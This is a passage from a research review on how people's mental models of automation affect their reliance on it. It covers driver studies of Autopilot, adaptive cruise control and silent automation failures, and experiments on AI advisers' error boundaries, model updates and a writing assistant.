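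Drivers can also misuse an accurate mental model. Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2025), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, observed 14 people during their first month with Autopilot in a 2020 Tesla Model 3. The car reminded inattentive drivers to pay attention, escalated the alerts if they did not respond, and eventually slowed down and locked them out of the system. Over the month, drivers learned to respond to the reminders faster, so fewer alerts escalated. But they also spent more time on other activities and looking away from the road, and they triggered more initial reminders.

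These drivers had learned to predict the safeguard very well. They knew roughly how long they could look away and what to do when the reminder came, and they did something else in between. Lockouts, of which there were 16 in all, also became rarer. Mueller and colleagues see a hopeful side to this, because people who learn a system's rules so readily could learn safer habits from stricter rules. But the result depends on which part of the system the driver's mental model describes. A month of reminders teaches drivers when to expect a reminder, but not when the car will fail to brake.

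### A silent failure on the fifth drive

None of the field trials included a planned automation failure. Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments*, included them in two simulator studies in Munich, with 22 and 23 drivers. Each driver made five 25-minute trips home through a simulated city, one or two days apart. The car steered and controlled its speed, and it responded correctly to traffic lights, pedestrians and road signs. Drivers could take their hands off the wheel and had a tablet with videos and a quiz within reach. Before every drive, the experimenter reminded them that they were responsible for monitoring the car and the road.

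A gaze monitor warned drivers who looked away from the road for more than five seconds at a time, or for ten seconds in any thirty. The researchers based these thresholds on current regulations and safety-rating rules.

In the study with 22 drivers, the automation worked perfectly until the last drive. In the other study, each drive took the 23 drivers through five situations that the automation could not handle, such as a difficult left turn, a parked postal van or heavy rain. Each time, the car sounded an alert and displayed a request to take over four seconds before the automation switched off.

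About 19 minutes into the fifth drive, every driver came upon a construction barricade in their lane, with a 10 km/h speed limit sign 50 metres before it. The car did not slow down, change lane or give a warning, and the display still showed the automation as active. A driver passing the sign at 30 km/h had 5.79 seconds to avoid hitting the barricade.

| | No announced limits | Announced limits |
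|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 22 | 23 |
| Intervened only after passing the sign, or not at all | 19 (86%) | 15 (65%) |
| Came within 1.5 seconds of a collision, or collided | 8 | 4 |
| Collided | 2 | 1 |

Nkusi and colleagues measured reaction times from the moment the car passed the sign, counting interventions before that point as negative. Drivers who had met announced limits reacted significantly faster (p = 0.039). The effect size was 0.67, meaning that a randomly chosen driver from that study would react faster than a randomly chosen driver from the other about 67% of the time. The other differences are less certain. A Fisher exact test comparing the 86% and 65% gives a p-value of about 0.17, and two collisions against one are too few to support much of a conclusion.

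The opposite result was also plausible, because a driver who has received 20 or more timely warnings might conclude that the car always detects when it needs help, and so stop watching for anything else. Nkusi and colleagues considered this beforehand and did not predict a direction. If the announced limits did make drivers faster, the benefit carried over to an obstacle not covered by those warnings and to a failure that came without a warning. That would be more encouraging than what Bahner and colleagues found with their diagnostic aid, where seeing it miss alarms did not make people check its advice.

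### Whether the announced limits made the difference

The researchers did not assign drivers to the two conditions at random. They ran the study without limits in the spring of 2024 and the one with limits that autumn, recruiting separately for each. Drivers in the autumn study already trusted the system significantly less before their first drive, so encountering limits cannot have caused that difference.

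About 35% of the group with limits also drove daily, compared with 14% of the other group, and people who drive every day might brake sooner for a barricade. On the other hand, fewer people in the group with limits had taken part in a simulator study before (35% against 64%). We can't tell how much these differences mattered, but they make the faster reactions weaker evidence for announcing limits than the same result would be in a randomised experiment.

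Over all the drives, trust averaged 3.54 in the group without limits and 3.21 in the group with them. The gap was there at the start, and the two groups did not differ significantly in how their trust developed over the five drives, although Nkusi and colleagues interpret the gap as drivers calibrating their trust to the system's performance. In both groups, trust measured before each drive rose over the five drives. People trusted the car a little more at the end of most drives and a little less when they came back a day or two later, but their trust fell after the silent failure.

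Drivers in both groups looked away from the road about 20% of the time, and this proportion did not change significantly with use. The gaze monitor may have kept it from rising. Individual glances away seemed to get longer over the first four drives, especially in the group without limits, although the researchers did not test this statistically. In that group, glances became shorter again on the fifth drive, before the failure. Nkusi and colleagues suggest that people might have expected something unusual in the final session. If so, the drivers were probably more alert than they would have been on an ordinary trip, where the failure would have caught more of them off guard.

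The group with limits also spent more time looking at the instrument cluster, which Nkusi and colleagues count as better monitoring. That is true for announced limits, because the takeover request appears on the cluster. During a silent failure, however, the cluster shows only that the automation is active, which is exactly what the driver expects to see, while the evidence that something is wrong is on the road ahead.

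The researchers did not test what either group believed about the system, and they suggest the development of mental models as a subject for future work. Drivers who had encountered the system's limits may have reacted faster because they had learned that the car cannot handle everything, or just because they had practiced taking over the controls 25 times. A questionnaire before the last drive would have helped to distinguish between these explanations.

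### How long caution lasts after a failure

The silent failure came at the end of the last drive, so Nkusi's team could not follow what happened next. *How Can I Trust You?* (Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek, 2025) examined recovery in a simulated car with a higher level of automation, SAE Level 3, which lets drivers do other things until the car asks them to take over. Forty people did three 15-minute motorway drives and could watch YouTube on a tablet. The experimenters did not tell them about any system limits.

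On the third drive, the car twice swerved hard into the neighbouring lane for about 20 seconds. This happened early in the drive for half of the drivers and late for the other half. Eight times during the drive, the experimenter asked the drivers over an intercom to rate their trust in the system at that moment from 1 to 7.

Trust dropped immediately after the first swerve, by an average of 31% among drivers who experienced it early and 35% among those who experienced it late, but the difference was not significant. Ebinger and colleagues had expected a late failure to reduce trust less, because they thought drivers with more experience would have a better mental model and so understand the failure better. An extra ten minutes or so of smooth driving evidently did not provide that understanding, probably because nothing in those minutes explained why the car might swerve.

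Among the 20 drivers whose failures came early, trust had begun to rise again ten seconds after the second swerve ended, and it had fully recovered before the drive ended about eleven minutes later. Drivers watched the road more when the car swerved but soon went back to the video. By the end of the drive, they were watching the road no more than at the beginning.

Manzey's students, by contrast, kept checking thoroughly even after their trust returned. One reason may be that their instructions required them to check, while Ebinger's drivers were allowed to watch videos. The type of failure probably matters too. A wrong diagnosis stays hidden unless someone checks the readings, so having seen one is a reason to keep checking. A driver can feel a car swerve without watching for it, and may reasonably think she would notice the next one.

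Drivers in this experiment also responded strongly to dangers they could see. On an earlier drive, the researchers added heavy rain, poor visibility, slight swerves within the lane and a threat to withhold half of the drivers' payment. Trust averaged 3.77 on that drive, compared with 5.72 on a drive in good weather. Drivers spent 27% of the time looking at the video instead of 42%, and took over manually 3.3 times on average instead of 1.3. Everyone did the good-weather drive first, so the order could have contributed, but growing familiarity would more likely have raised trust than lowered it.

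Without any instruction about system limits, these drivers adjusted their attention sensibly when it rained or the car wobbled. Knowing the limits matters more when the road is dry and the car is driving smoothly towards something it will not detect. Ebinger and colleagues call for experiments comparing drivers who know that the automation can fail with drivers who do not, which would show whether knowing this changes how long drivers stay cautious.

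## Experiments comparing better-informed and less-informed drivers

Testing whether knowledge protects drivers requires comparing people who differ in what they know but are otherwise alike. Few experiments do this, and their results seem to conflict. In an American simulator study, drivers who understood adaptive cruise control (ACC) well reacted sooner when it failed than drivers who understood it less well. On a Swedish test track, more than a quarter of drivers hit an object in their lane, although researchers had taught them that they might have to avoid one.

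### Strong and weak mental models of ACC

Gaspar, Carney and colleagues (2020), in *The Impact of Driver’s Mental Models of Advanced Vehicle Technologies on Safety*, wanted two groups whose mental models of ACC were as different as possible. They gave 231 people a four-question test. The 80 people with no more than one right answer could join a "weak" group, and the 60 with three or four could join a "strong" group. The researchers turned away the 91 who got two right. They recruited 80 drivers and ended up with 39 in each group. (Carney and colleagues later compared new ACC owners with these two groups.)

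The researchers then used training to widen the gap. The weak group saw short lists of instructions for switching ACC on and off and setting the speed. The strong group saw diagrams from an owner's manual and detailed explanations of what ACC does and where it fails. During a 20-minute practice drive, a researcher gave minimal answers to the weak group's questions but gave the strong group more detail, such as that the radar detects only what is directly in front of it.

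After the practice drive, the strong group averaged 92% on questions about ACC's limits and the weak group averaged 47%. Most of the questions were true or false, so a driver who guessed would have scored about 40%. Even so, 36 of the 39 drivers in the weak group felt that their knowledge of ACC's functions and limits had improved.

Everyone then drove for about 40 minutes. In three events, ACC did nothing to help:

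| Event | Drivers who deactivated ACC | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Car ahead moves over and reveals a slow motorcycle | More of the strong group than of the weak group | 5 weak, 2 strong |
| Car ahead moves over and reveals roadworks | Nearly everyone in both groups | None |
| Car ahead drifts towards the shoulder and ACC loses it | Similar in both groups | 1 strong |

Among drivers who deactivated ACC, usually by braking, the weak group did so later in all three events. Chance alone would produce a difference this large about 7% of the time (p = 0.07). The weak group also came closer to the obstacle (p = 0.04). Drivers who left ACC on had to change lanes instead. The weak group seemed slower to do that too, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.11).

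The comparison of deactivation times leaves out everyone who never deactivated ACC. In the motorcycle event, more of those drivers were in the weak group, so the real gap may be larger than reported. The collisions are weaker evidence, because even if the two groups were equally safe, a split at least this uneven in the seven motorcycle collisions would occur about 43% of the time.

In another event, the car ahead moved over to reveal a vehicle doing 30 mph, and ACC detected it and slowed down. Twenty-five drivers left ACC on, 16 from the weak group and 9 from the strong group. Among those who deactivated it, the two groups were about equally fast (p = 0.57). Gaspar and colleagues point out that neither choice was clearly safer, since ACC was keeping a gap. The strong group was faster only when ACC failed, which suggests that their advantage came from what they expected of ACC rather than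 from generally quicker reactions, although this event was also less urgent than the others.

The experiment cannot separate the effect of the training from the effect of what people already knew. Eighteen of the strong group had driven a car with ACC before, compared with three of the weak group. People who already understand ACC may also be more interested in cars, or more careful. Gaspar and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest assigning drivers to training at random. In a simulator experiment, Beggiato and Krems gave matched groups different descriptions of the same ACC. This is better evidence that information alone can make a difference, but the lasting effects they found were on trust and acceptance.

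The conditions also made knowledge unusually likely to help. The researchers based the edge cases on limits listed in owners' manuals, and the strong group's training used a manual too. In an assessment just before the drive, all drivers answered a question about whether ACC would correctly detect motorcycles that were not in the centre of the lane. A driver who had just answered "no" was much better prepared than an owner who had read the same warning in a manual a year earlier.

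Knowledge may also help before anything goes wrong. *Advanced vehicle technology* also involved 78 drivers and appears to describe the same experiment. It reports that drivers with more accurate mental models looked at the road ahead more often early in normal driving. Gaspar and colleagues cite a survey by Dickie and Boyle, where drivers who knew ACC's limits were less likely to use it in risky places such as curvy roads. Drivers who switch ACC off before a winding road do not need to react quickly to it losing track of the car ahead.

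Most owners probably know less than the strong group did. Huang, He and colleagues (2023) surveyed 287 users of driver aids in China for *Beyond adaptive cruise control and lane centering control* and classed only 27 of them as having a relatively strong mental model of ACC and lane centring.

### Crashing with eyes on the object

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports three test-track experiments with 106 drivers. The researchers all worked for Volvo. Their best-known result comes from the 76 drivers in the last two experiments. *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) later analysed those drivers' reactions in detail.

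Sixteen of these drivers received written instructions and 60 received more detailed classroom training. The researchers told all of them to supervise the car continuously, as in normal driving, and to intervene whenever necessary. The researchers also described situations in which the driver would have to act, including potholes and objects in the lane.

The drivers then supervised a Volvo XC90 for 30 minutes as it steered and followed another car at up to 70 km/h. The researchers used a safety driver in the back seat to make the automation seem almost perfect. The car reminded drivers to watch the road if they looked away too long or too often, and 30 of them also had to keep their hands on the wheel.

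Finally, drivers approached an object in their lane, either a garbage bag or a balloon made to look like a stationary car. They could first see it from a crest, about 11 seconds before they would reach it. The car ahead then hid the object until swerving out of the lane about three seconds before impact. The Volvo did not brake, steer away or give a warning.

Twenty-one of the 76 drivers crashed, all with their eyes on the object:

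| | Stationary car | Garbage bag |
|---|---|---|
| Hands on the wheel optional | 3 of 15 crashed | 9 of 31 crashed |
| Hands on the wheel required | 5 of 15 crashed | 4 of 15 crashed |

The drivers with written instructions were all in the group of 31. Everyone in the other three groups had received classroom training, and 12 of those 45 drivers (27%) crashed, so the more thorough training did not prevent crashes either.

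But every driver had received some instruction. The experiment shows that the instructions did not prevent every crash, but without an uninstructed group it cannot show whether they reduced the crash rate from, say, 50% to 28%, or had no effect.

### Why drivers who were looking did not act in time

Victor and colleagues concluded that the drivers who crashed had expected the car to deal with the object. According to Pipkorn and colleagues, 95% of them said so afterwards. If so, these drivers recognised what was on the road but wrongly predicted what the car would do about it.

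Slow reactions, another possible explanation, don't seem to account for many of the crashes. *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* (Paula, Bauder and colleagues, 2023) reviews research on reaction times and concludes that drivers usually need 0.6 to 1.2 seconds to begin steering after an urgent surprise. It also cites evidence that drivers with their hands off the wheel need about 0.3 seconds more. Even a slow driver should therefore have begun to steer about a second and a half before impact, but about a third of those who crashed never touched the wheel, and nearly half never steered.

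The time drivers needed to move their hands does not seem to explain the delay, because drivers who had to keep their hands on the wheel did not steer sooner. The median driver in that group began steering 1.31 seconds before reaching the object, compared with 1.58 seconds for drivers without the requirement, and the difference was not significant.

Pipkorn and colleagues also compared drivers by how much they said they had trusted the car to handle the situation. The 46 high-trust drivers and the 26 low-trust drivers first looked surprised roughly seven and a half seconds before reaching the object. But the median high-trust driver began steering 0.8 seconds later than the median low-trust driver, after travelling about 16 metres further. All 21 drivers who crashed were in the high-trust group.

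The drivers rated their trust after the event, so its outcome may have influenced their answers. They had a reason to say they trusted the car if they had just hit a garbage bag without steering, and to say they didn't if they had swerved.

An experiment by Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues, which Pipkorn's team describes, avoids this problem. A vehicle ahead braked while drivers were using either adaptive cruise control (ACC) that had silently failed or ordinary cruise control, which never brakes for traffic. Neither group had been using the accelerator, but the ACC drivers took longer to brake. The obvious difference is that only they had reason to expect the car to brake for them.

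*Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* (2026) similarly reports that drivers in a simulator responded to hazards later with partial automation than when driving manually. Only one event showed a significant effect of automation on when drivers first looked at the hazard, and the researchers suspect this result was due to chance. The delay seems to arise mostly between seeing a hazard and acting on it.

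Expecting the car to act can slow a driver's response. Suppose a driver sees an object three seconds before impact and needs 1.5 seconds to react and put her hands on the wheel. If she first waits one second to see whether the car will brake, she has half a second left after reacting, in which the car travels about 10 metres. That wait would be harmless in most traffic, but here it is enough to cause a crash.

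Drivers may also have misjudged the hazard. A garbage bag might be empty, so driving over it might seem safer than swerving. This probably affected some drivers, since in a direct comparison 25 of 30 steered when the obstacle was the bag and 29 of 30 when it was the car. But it cannot be the main explanation, because about the same proportion of drivers crashed into the car (8 of 30) as into the bag (13 of 46).

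Expectation does not fully explain the crashes either. Most high-trust drivers said they had expected the car to act, but 25 of the 46 avoided the object. Drivers who crashed seemed to show surprise later than those who did not, although the difference did not meet the researchers' strict threshold for significance. About 70% of the drivers who crashed had also paid little attention to the road ahead during the preceding half hour, so some of them may have been less aware of what was happening when the object appeared.

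The drivers may have trusted the researchers as well as the car. They knew they were in a study on a test track, with two staff members in the back seat, and could reasonably have assumed that Volvo would not let them hit anything. On a public road, they would have had less reason to wait.

### Telling drivers that a car is more or less capable

Russell, Atwood and McLaughlin (2021), in *Driver Expectations for System Control Errors, Driver Engagement, and Crash Avoidance*, gave some of their 96 drivers an accurate description of a car and others an inaccurate one. The car was an Infiniti Q50 whose steering the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute had modified to have two settings. The more capable setting kept the car in the centre of the lane and handled most bends. With the less capable one, the car drifted from side to side and could not get around bends without help.

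Before driving, half of the people assigned to each setting were told that they would "likely need to intervene". The others were told that they might have to "in rare circumstances". Each description was therefore accurate for only half of the drivers who heard it.

All participants drove for about 45 minutes on public roads and then moved to a test track, where the researchers invited them to text or watch videos on some stretches. On the seventh stretch, either the participant's car began to leave its lane or the vehicle in front swerved away to reveal another that had slowed from 40 mph to 20 mph.

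Neither the description nor the car's real capability significantly affected how long these events took to resolve. However, the researchers had varied only what they told people about steering. The hazard from the slower vehicle concerned speed, which the car's ordinary ACC could handle. Several drivers let it do so because, they said, they wanted to "see what the car would do".

The measure was also a poor test of drivers' reactions. The researchers counted the event with the slower vehicle as resolved once ACC had matched that vehicle's speed, even if the driver had done nothing. They analysed both kinds of event together, which might have hidden any benefit the steering lesson had when the car left its lane.

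The descriptions did seem to affect behaviour before the surprise. On public roads, drivers who expected capable steering had about three times the odds of keeping both hands off the wheel most of the time, regardless of how capable the steering really was. This estimate is very uncertain (95% confidence interval 1.0 to 9.3). Drivers kept their hands on the wheel throughout 129 of the 288 short samples of road driving, and these samples were almost evenly divided between the two descriptions.

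On the test track, drivers of the more capable car who had heard an accurate description of it looked away from the road more than those who wrongly believed it would often need help. The difference was 6.4 percentage points, or about one second in every fifteen. Accurate information that a system rarely fails can therefore increase reliance on it. Whether this is over-reliance depends on the stakes, but an extra second with eyes off the road is hard to justify at 40 mph in a car that needs supervision.

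After the surprise, drivers in every group looked at the road more and were more likely to have their hands on the wheel. During videos, the share of time they spent looking away fell by eight percentage points. They became more careful even though the researchers had told them that no more surprises were planned. Their reported trust did not fall significantly.

### Knowing the correct response but not making it

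In Russell's experiment, drivers could get through the event with the slower vehicle without doing anything. Paula and colleagues instead tested a malfunction that required an unusual response. Their 32 drivers supervised a simulated, partially automated car on country roads. As a vehicle ahead moved into a turning lane, the car wrongly treated it as an obstacle and braked hard, with a truck following behind. Drivers call this phantom braking, and here they could override it only by pressing the accelerator.

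Twenty-five of the 32 drivers failed to override the braking. Sixteen drivers had received an information sheet, based on Volkswagen and Tesla manuals, that described the system's limits and how to override its mistakes. Only seven drivers succeeded, so at least nine of the informed drivers must have failed.

The informed drivers were also the ones with previous experience of driver aids, so if they did better than the others, that could be due to either the sheet or their experience. But even both advantages together were not enough for most of them.

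Drivers must have found it difficult to remember the correct response under pressure. A car braking from 100 km/h at the simulated rate stops in less than six seconds. In that time, the driver had to realise that the braking was a mistake, remember how to cancel it and press the accelerator while the car displayed a collision warning. Drivers have spent years learning to brake when they think they are about to hit something, and reading an information sheet once is unlikely to override that habit.

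The same drivers encountered a bend where the car could not stay in its lane. Only one of the 32, who reported little confidence in such systems, had taken over before the bend. The other 31 all crossed into the oncoming lane. They all said they recognised the need to act as the car neared or began to cross the centre line, with no significant difference between the informed and uninformed groups.

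Even an accurate rule would not have told them when to take over. The simulated system could produce a sideways acceleration of at most 3 m/s², and the bend had a radius of 190 metres. The highest speed at which it could hold the bend was therefore:

v = √(3 × 190) ≈ 24 m/s, or about 86 km/h

A driver who knows that the system can fail on tight bends still has to recognise that a particular bend is too tight at her current speed. The car had already handled several bends in the preceding 8.7 kilometres, which gave her reason to think it could handle this one.

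### Why the results differ

The American and Swedish results are compatible, because knowledge can reduce crashes without preventing all of them. Gaspar and colleagues compared drivers who knew more with drivers who knew less, while Victor and colleagues counted how many instructed drivers crashed. Even in the American experiment, three drivers in the strong group had collisions.

Differences between the experiments can account for much of the rest:

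| Experiment | What the researchers taught | What happened before the hazard | Could drivers recognise the condition in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaspar and colleagues | ACC's limits | Questions about those limits, then part of a 40-minute drive | Yes |
| Victor and colleagues | Limits and the duty to supervise | 30 minutes without a failure | Yes, but with only about three seconds to act |
| Russell and colleagues | How capable the steering was | 45 minutes on the road, then six stretches of track | The lesson did not cover the slower vehicle |
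| Paula and colleagues, phantom braking | Limits and how to override mistakes | An introductory lap and several kilometres of driving | Only after the braking began |
| Paula and colleagues, bend | Limits and how to override mistakes | An introductory lap and several kilometres of driving | Not until the car neared the centre line |

The match between the hazard and what drivers were told clearly matters, since a warning about steering gives a driver no particular reason to watch for a slow vehicle. But a match is not enough, because Volvo's researchers had specifically mentioned objects in the lane.

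Drivers' experiences after the lesson may explain more. In the Swedish experiment, the car drove flawlessly for 30 minutes, which gave drivers fresh evidence that it could cope. In the American one, the three failures came within a single drive, so anyone who noticed that ACC failed to respond to the motorcycle had reason to be suspicious afterwards. This could explain why the strong group was more likely to deactivate ACC for the motorcycle, which came first, but not for the later events, when the weak group had also seen ACC fail. But the events differed in other ways, and almost any driver would brake for roadworks.

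All of these tests took place on the same day as the lesson, so they show little about how long its benefits last. The American drivers also steered throughout, while the Swedish drivers had little to do but watch. A lesson may be easier to apply when the driver is already controlling part of the car.

The two teams also mean different things by a good mental model. Gaspar and colleagues attribute the Swedish crashes to weak mental models, because the drivers were unsure whether the car would respond. On that view, a driver who can state the limit but still waits for the car to brake lacks an accurate model. This nearly makes accurate models protective by definition, since any driver who relies on the car at the wrong moment must have had a poor one. Researchers can avoid the problem by measuring knowledge separately from behaviour, as Gaspar's team did with its assessment.

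### Teaching limits, responsibility and practice

Lessons about limits cover the situations the car cannot handle, while lessons about responsibility teach drivers that they are still driving, whatever the car seems able to do. The second kind is appealing because no list of limits can be complete, and a driver who feels responsible for every obstacle does not need to remember whether the car detects motorcycles.

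Victor and colleagues told all 76 drivers about this responsibility, so their experiment suggests that telling drivers is not enough. They recommend that manufacturers either design automation that does not rely on the driver or make it unmistakable that the car needs an active driver. Russell and colleagues recommend describing a car's capabilities as accurately as possible. But in their own results, the drivers who accurately expected capable steering looked away more, which suggests a problem with that advice.

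Neither team compared lessons about limits with lessons about responsibility. Researchers could do so by randomly assigning drivers to receive one lesson, the other, both or neither, and then exposing them to one hazard listed in the lesson about limits and one that was not. If lessons about limits work by helping people recognise particular situations, they should help mainly with the listed hazard. Lessons about responsibility should help with both hazards, if they help at all.

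Practice is a third possibility. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Change in Mental Models of ADAS in Relation to Quantity and Quality of Exposure* describes a project on how the number and types of edge cases drivers encounter affect their understanding of ACC. According to ITS Digest's *Exposure to Edge-Cases Helps Drivers Use ADAS*, drivers who encountered both rare edge cases and routine events understood ACC better than those who encountered only routine events. This result concerns drivers' knowledge, and the phantom-braking experiment shows why researchers should also test their responses. Pressing the accelerator several times in a simulator might prepare drivers better than reading that they should press it.

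In 2025, Salehi and colleagues concluded that drivers need training to use systems such as Tesla's Autopilot safely. To find out which kind of training works, a trial would have to compare several kinds and retest drivers after weeks of uneventful driving, when they may have forgotten what they learned.

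## Experiments with AI advisers and writing assistants

Nobody can list a chatbot's main limits in a page or two, as an owner's manual can for adaptive cruise control (ACC). People ask chatbots about everything from tax law to broken spreadsheets, and a chatbot may answer a hard question correctly and then get an easier one wrong.

A chatbot's mistakes are also harder to notice. When adaptive cruise control fails to brake, the driver can see the gap to the car ahead closing. A false sentence usually reads as smoothly as a true one, so a user who doesn't already know the answer sees no sign that her expectation was wrong. The company that runs the chatbot can also replace the underlying model overnight without changing the chatbot's name or interface, which leaves the user predicting the new model's failures from months of experience with the old one.

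### Error boundaries

The error boundary of an AI system is the line between the inputs it handles correctly and those it gets wrong. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, write it as a function. If x is an input, such as a patient's record, and h(x) is the AI's recommendation, then:

f(x, h(x)) = T if the recommendation is correct, and F if it is not

The user's mental model of the boundary is a similar map, from inputs to "trust" or "do not trust":

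m(x′) = T if the user trusts the AI to get this input right, and F if not

The second formula has x′ instead of x because the user and the AI may have different information. A doctor may know that a patient skips her tablets, which isn't in the medical record, while the AI may use trends in test results that the doctor hasn't looked at.

A user who expects the AI to be right where it is wrong accepts a bad recommendation. If she expects an error where there is none, she rejects or redoes work that was fine. Her mental model of the AI's errors is purely functional knowledge, since she could predict them perfectly without knowing anything about how the AI works inside. Bansal and colleagues note that a fuller model would give a probability of error and take account of the AI's stated confidence.

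### Simple and consistent boundaries

Bansal and colleagues used a game to test which boundaries people can learn. In it, an AI called Marvin labeled objects on an assembly line as defective or not. The correct labels were random, so players could not learn to do the job themselves. For each object, they could accept Marvin's label or press a button that always gave the right label but earned nothing. Accepting a correct label earned 4 cents and accepting a wrong one lost 16, so accepting made money on average only when the chance of an error was below 20%. Players saw the result after every choice.

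In one version, Marvin was wrong about every small circle and right about everything else. One player first learned to overrule it on small red circles. She wrongly accepted its advice on small blue circles several times before learning to overrule those too, and then made another mistake on a red one. She took about 45 rounds to behave as though size and shape mattered and colour did not, even though the rule was simple and she had money at stake and immediate feedback.

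Players earned more when one rule described all of Marvin's errors ("red and square") than when it took two ("red and square, or small and circle"). They earned less when the objects had more visible features, which gave players more possible rules to consider.

Players also found Marvin's errors harder to learn when some fell outside the rule. When Marvin was wrong about only 85% or 70% of the objects that fitted the rule, but always right about those that didn't, players still improved with practice. When it was wrong about 85% of the objects that fitted the rule and 15% of those that didn't, they hardly improved, and only about half of them chose the best action even late in the game. This was partly because accepting Marvin's label outside the rule now earned an average of 1 cent (0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16) instead of 4, so a few unlucky rounds could make the right policy appear to lose money.

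These results probably overstate how well the players did, because the researchers discarded the lowest-scoring quarter to remove people who weren't trying, and some of those discarded may have tried and failed. The boundaries were also far tidier than any chatbot's. A chatbot that is mostly reliable but sometimes wrong on any subject most resembles the version that players couldn't learn. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) still describes comparisons between different patterns of AI error as rare.

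### When an update moves the boundary

In a study of backward compatibility, Bansal and colleagues replaced the AI adviser Marvin halfway through a 150-round game with a version that was right 85% of the time instead of 80%. For some players, the new version made no new errors. For example, if Marvin had been wrong about blue squares, it might now be wrong only about small blue squares. These players did better than players who kept the old version. For others, the new version made errors on objects that Marvin had labelled correctly before the update, and they did worse than players who kept the old version.

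The loss can be so large because the update can introduce errors on objects where players trust Marvin. Suppose a player has learned exactly which 80 of every 100 objects Marvin gets right. After the update, Marvin gets 85 right, but all 15 of its errors are among the 80 she trusts it on.

| Situation | Labels she accepts | Errors among them | Earnings per 100 objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version, boundary learned | 80 | 0 | $3.20 |
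| Update with no new errors, old habits | 80 | 0 | $3.20 |
| Update with 15 new errors, old habits | 80 | 15 | $0.20 |
| Either update, new boundary learned | 85 | 0 | $3.40 |

The more accurate Marvin is worth at most 20 cents more to her, but it costs her $3.00 until she notices that it now makes errors in different cases.

Bansal and colleagues also checked whether ordinary machine learning produces such updates. They trained programs to predict reoffending, deaths in hospital and loan defaults, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. Their measure of compatibility was:

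C = (cases that both versions get right) ÷ (cases that the old version got right)

Compatibility, the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also got right, ranged from 40% to 76%, although every new version performed better than the old one. At 40%, the new version gets six of every ten of those cases wrong. Penalizing new errors during training raised compatibility, at first with little loss of performance. These were small programs and the increase in training data was large, so the percentages are weak evidence about updates to a present-day chatbot. But an update to any system can improve its performance and still introduce errors in cases that users have stopped checking.

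### Expecting one general ability

Marvin's players started with no experience of it, but people who start using a real AI system already have ideas about what it can do. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) asked 203 people to answer 16 sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and maths. After each set, the participants estimated their own score and that of either another person or an AI. The researchers had chosen AI systems that scored about as well as the other people in each subject.

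Participants who got no feedback thought that the AI had beaten them by 3.0 points per set on average, and that another person had beaten them by 0.8. The other two-thirds of participants saw the true scores after each set. Their estimates improved quickly over the first four to six sets and slowly after that. By the end, they still rated an accurate AI about 0.6 points higher than an equally accurate person. For a less accurate AI, the difference was about 0.2 points.

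This overestimate is partly due to when the experiment took place, in January 2023, and to the researchers' deliberate choice of language models that were no better than people. Someone who expects a leading AI to beat people at trivia today would usually be right.

Another of their findings may be less dated. Participants expected the AI's scores in the four subjects to be much more closely related than another person's, although the true scores were about equally related for both. When a weaker AI did worse overall than expected, participants lowered their estimates for all four subjects, including maths and video games, where they had already been underestimating it. Like a driver who pools all her experience into a single failure rate, they underestimated the AI in its best subjects and overestimated it in its worst.

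People judging the AI treated its ability as varying somewhat by subject. A statistical model with a separate ability for each subject predicted their estimates better than a model with a single overall ability. With only four sets per subject as evidence, it was sensible to give some weight to the overall average. But people judging another person had just as little evidence, and they separated the subjects more.

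### Explaining how a writing assistant works

If experience teaches people the boundary slowly or incompletely, an explanation might help. Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026), in *From Use to Oversight*, tested whether people supervise an AI writing assistant better when they understand how it works. They recruited 48 people who knew little about such assistants and randomly assigned each to watch one of two videos:

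- The functional video lasted four minutes and showed how to request suggestions and how to steer them by typing instructions.
- The structural video lasted nearly nine minutes. It included all of this and also explained that a large language model generates a list of suggestions, that software filters the list, and that the existing text and the instructions affect what the model produces.

Each participant then had 15 to 20 minutes to write a cover letter for a customer service job. Pressing the Tab key brought up to five suggestions for what to write next. The researchers made sure that two of every five suggestions contained a spelling or grammatical error. They expected the structural group to accept fewer of the faulty suggestions and to write letters with fewer mistakes.

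The structural group understood the system better, judging by their answers to questions about its inner workings. But Grammarly, a commercial grammar checker, found more errors per word in their letters, a moderate difference (d = 0.67). The structural group also accepted more flawed suggestions per word. The groups did not differ significantly in how often they requested, accepted or edited suggestions, or in how researchers rated the relevance, flow and tone of their letters.

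Rismani and colleagues suggest that the explanation may have made the assistant seem more competent, so people trusted it too much. The structural group found the assistant easier to use, but this difference was not significant after the researchers corrected for the number of ratings they compared.

The content of the lesson may matter more. It covered how the assistant makes suggestions, but not when they are wrong. The errors came from an extra step that the lesson left out, in which the software prompted the language model to rewrite some suggestions with a mistake in them. A participant who understood the video perfectly would have predicted correct grammar, since language models normally produce it, and might have assumed that the filter removed mistakes. In the American experiment on ACC, by contrast, the strong group learned specific limits. Neither of Rismani's groups learned from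 the videos when the assistant would make mistakes, so the result doesn't count against teaching people when a system fails.

In interviews afterwards, participants in both groups said they had noticed mistakes in the suggestions on their own. Some avoided the flawed suggestions, and others accepted them and corrected them later. Nobody described leaving an error in, but many letters evidently contained some. Knowing that the aid made mistakes was not enough for participants to catch every one, much as the students in Berlin called up a contradictory reading but failed to take it in.

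### How far to trust the result

The true difference between the groups could be much smaller than the observed one. With 24 people in each group, a 95% confidence interval for the effect size runs from about 0.1 to 1.25. The researchers had predicted a difference in the opposite direction, so a two-sided test is appropriate. It gives a p-value of about 0.025.

Their pilot study had suggested the opposite. Among its eight participants, 22% of the suggestions accepted by the functional group contained errors, compared with 11% for the structural group and 40% expected from choosing at random. The pilot was too small to outweigh the study of 48 people, but the reversal is a reminder of how much results vary between small samples of writers.

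The tests on flawed suggestions were exploratory, and the researchers did not correct them for multiple comparisons. The difference in flawed suggestions per word (p of about 0.015) would remain significant after correction for the two exploratory measures, but not for all the outcomes in the study. The share of accepted suggestions that were flawed differed less clearly (p = 0.084).

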